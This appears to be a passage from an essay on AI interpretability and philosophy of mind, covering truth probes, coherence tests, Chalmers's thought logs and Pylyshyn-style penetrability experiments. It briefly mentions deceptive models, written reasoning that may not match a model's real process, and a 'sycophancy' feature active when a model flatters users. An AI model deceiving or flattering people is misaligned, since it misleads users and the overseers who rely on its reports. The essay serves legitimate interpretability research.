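A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one on claims such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added claims containing "not", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe must have been detecting something that coincides with truth in simple sentences. Such coincidences are hard to avoid, because test claims have to be uncontroversial, and uncontroversial truths are also easy to verify online and widely believed.

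We can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. In a 2024 study that Ku and colleagues discuss, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite systematically failed to add up to 1, and people's often fail to as well. Even perfect coherence wouldn't show that a model tracks truth, because judging claims by whether most Westerners believe them would also produce fairly coherent verdicts.

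The evidence for uniformity was weak in 2024. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that the direction separating true from false claims about cities differed between positively and negatively phrased claims.

Use is the hardest standard to test. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined examples, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If we change the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence it was using the state as a belief. But an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, and they would use them to say different things. So we can't work out exactly what a belief should make a model do without knowing its goals, which was also the problem in the Garfield example.

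These standards are closer to Pylyshyn's approach than to Newell's. Newell allowed an observer to ascribe knowledge from behaviour alone, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein look for a particular state, because we have much less behaviour to go on with a language model than with a person but can inspect everything inside it. They also want the ascription to be useful to the people who study the model. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and think better tools may reveal uniform representations that simple probes miss. A state could then come to count as more belief-like without the network changing.

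### Logging thoughts

Chalmers thinks we should identify a model's propositional attitudes as well as its active concepts, a project he calls propositional interpretability. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards something that can be true or false. If the concept "earthquake" is active, the model might believe that an earthquake has happened, think one is likely, or have the goal of causing one.

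His main challenge for researchers is to build a thought log, a record of a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of moving it there, and finally the move.

A complete log of a network's attitudes is probably impossible. Someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Newell similarly argues that no finite structure can contain an agent's knowledge. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes active at the time, which a network would encode in its activations. Its standing beliefs, such as where Paris is, would be in its weights.

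Existing methods each capture only part of a trained network's content. Probes usually test for one proposition at a time, which researchers have to think of in advance. A model's written reasoning comes in sentences, but may not match the process that produced its answer. The Jacobian lens can find concepts that nobody was looking for, but its readings are a "bag of concepts". "Dogs", "cats" and "chase" would appear whether the dogs were chasing the cats or the reverse.

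Chalmers sees more promise in a 2024 method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues. One probe finds names in the activations, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country from how the network links its representations. Together they can decode "Greg lives in Italy" from a story with several people in it. The method depends on a kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network would need, in which the parts of a proposition are separate and the network can combine them in new ways. But it works only for the kinds of proposition that its designers built in, and it finds only beliefs.

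### Telling a model otherwise

A language model's weights resemble a functional architecture in that they usually stay the same while people use the model. But if the weights also contain standing beliefs, they include what Pylyshyn would count as knowledge. Cognitive penetrability, his test of whether a process changes in a way that makes sense given the system's beliefs and goals, might help to separate the two. Two of the Anthropic results illustrate how the test could work, although the researchers designed the experiments for other purposes.

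In one experiment, the model was given a record of its past choices between A and B, the last of which was A. It was then told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to repeat its choice or switch. The lens found words such as "repeat" after "happy" and "switch" after "sad", and the model chose A and B respectively. Swapping these states reversed both choices. A good outcome is a reason to repeat a choice, so the process behind the choice looks penetrable. To explain it, we would have to mention what the model had been told about the outcome. A stricter test would also tell the model that someone had mixed up the results for A and B, and check whether its choices reversed.

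In the other experiment, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while thinking about something else. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits, it copied the sentence, and "orange" appeared in the lens. A topic almost never appeared if the instructions didn't mention it. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it, and most often when the model was told to think about it. "Don't think about" worked less well than "ignore". People have a similar problem when told not to think about a white bear.

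This effect persists despite the contrary instruction, so it could come from a fixed process that activates a concept whenever its name appears. But the instruction reduces the effect, which suggests that such a process accounts for only part of it. The remaining activation may not go against the instruction either, since a model may have to represent citrus fruits to identify what to ignore. As usual with Pylyshyn's test, we can conclude little from a process's failure to respond.

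### Are the labels only a gloss?

Sceptics can accept all these results and still say that words like "spider" and "Spanish" belong to the researchers' descriptions and not to the networks. This position would extend Egan's view that talk of edges is a gloss on Marr's theory. Vilas and colleagues point out that even research that starts from a network's smallest parts relies heavily on human interpretation.

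Chalmers gives two examples that support this worry. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a second network to redescribe the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet using 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at a time. One unit responds to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But other bridges can activate the unit too, so "Golden Gate Bridge" may be too narrow a label. Another unit, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters people. As Chalmers says, a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this unit may reflect the model's behaviour rather than anything it represents.

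Interventions can show that some of these labels are wrong. If amplifying the bridge unit made the model talk about famous bridges in general, we would have to change the label. In the spider experiment, swapping in an ant had to change the answer to 6 legs for the labels to hold, and the researchers couldn't choose that result. So the labels are not arbitrary, though several may still fit the same experiments.

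Some sceptics argue that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein, who quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan making this argument, reply that it confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution rewards having descendants, but people still came to track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Keller and Eisenmann also think the argument misunderstands optimization. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply shows only that a model might represent facts in order to predict text. Experiments like the spider swap can help to determine whether it does.

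A stronger objection is that we could, in principle, predict everything a network does from its weights and inputs, without mentioning content. Chalmers accepts this and agrees that such an account will often predict better. But he thinks it would be very hard for people to understand, would not give the system's reasons and might miss generalizations. This is Pylyshyn's argument applied to machines. The giant table of chess moves is a problem for it here too. The argument is more convincing for the France and China swap, because one change to one state inside the network accounts for the pattern.

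Chalmers avoids disputes about whether machines have minds by allowing generalized attitudes, which include a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees. This makes content much easier to ascribe, but the ascriptions are less informative. Pylyshyn would reject the thermostat example, and Herrmann and Levinstein think ascribing beliefs to a model would not be very useful if none of its states met their standards.

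Even a state that met all four standards might not have a single correct label. If Burge is right that content depends partly on surroundings, we can't determine what a network's state is about from its weights and activations alone. Chalmers suggests that we could then replace a label such as "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which would serve most purposes as well. We couldn't tell which of the two labels is right by swapping states inside the network.
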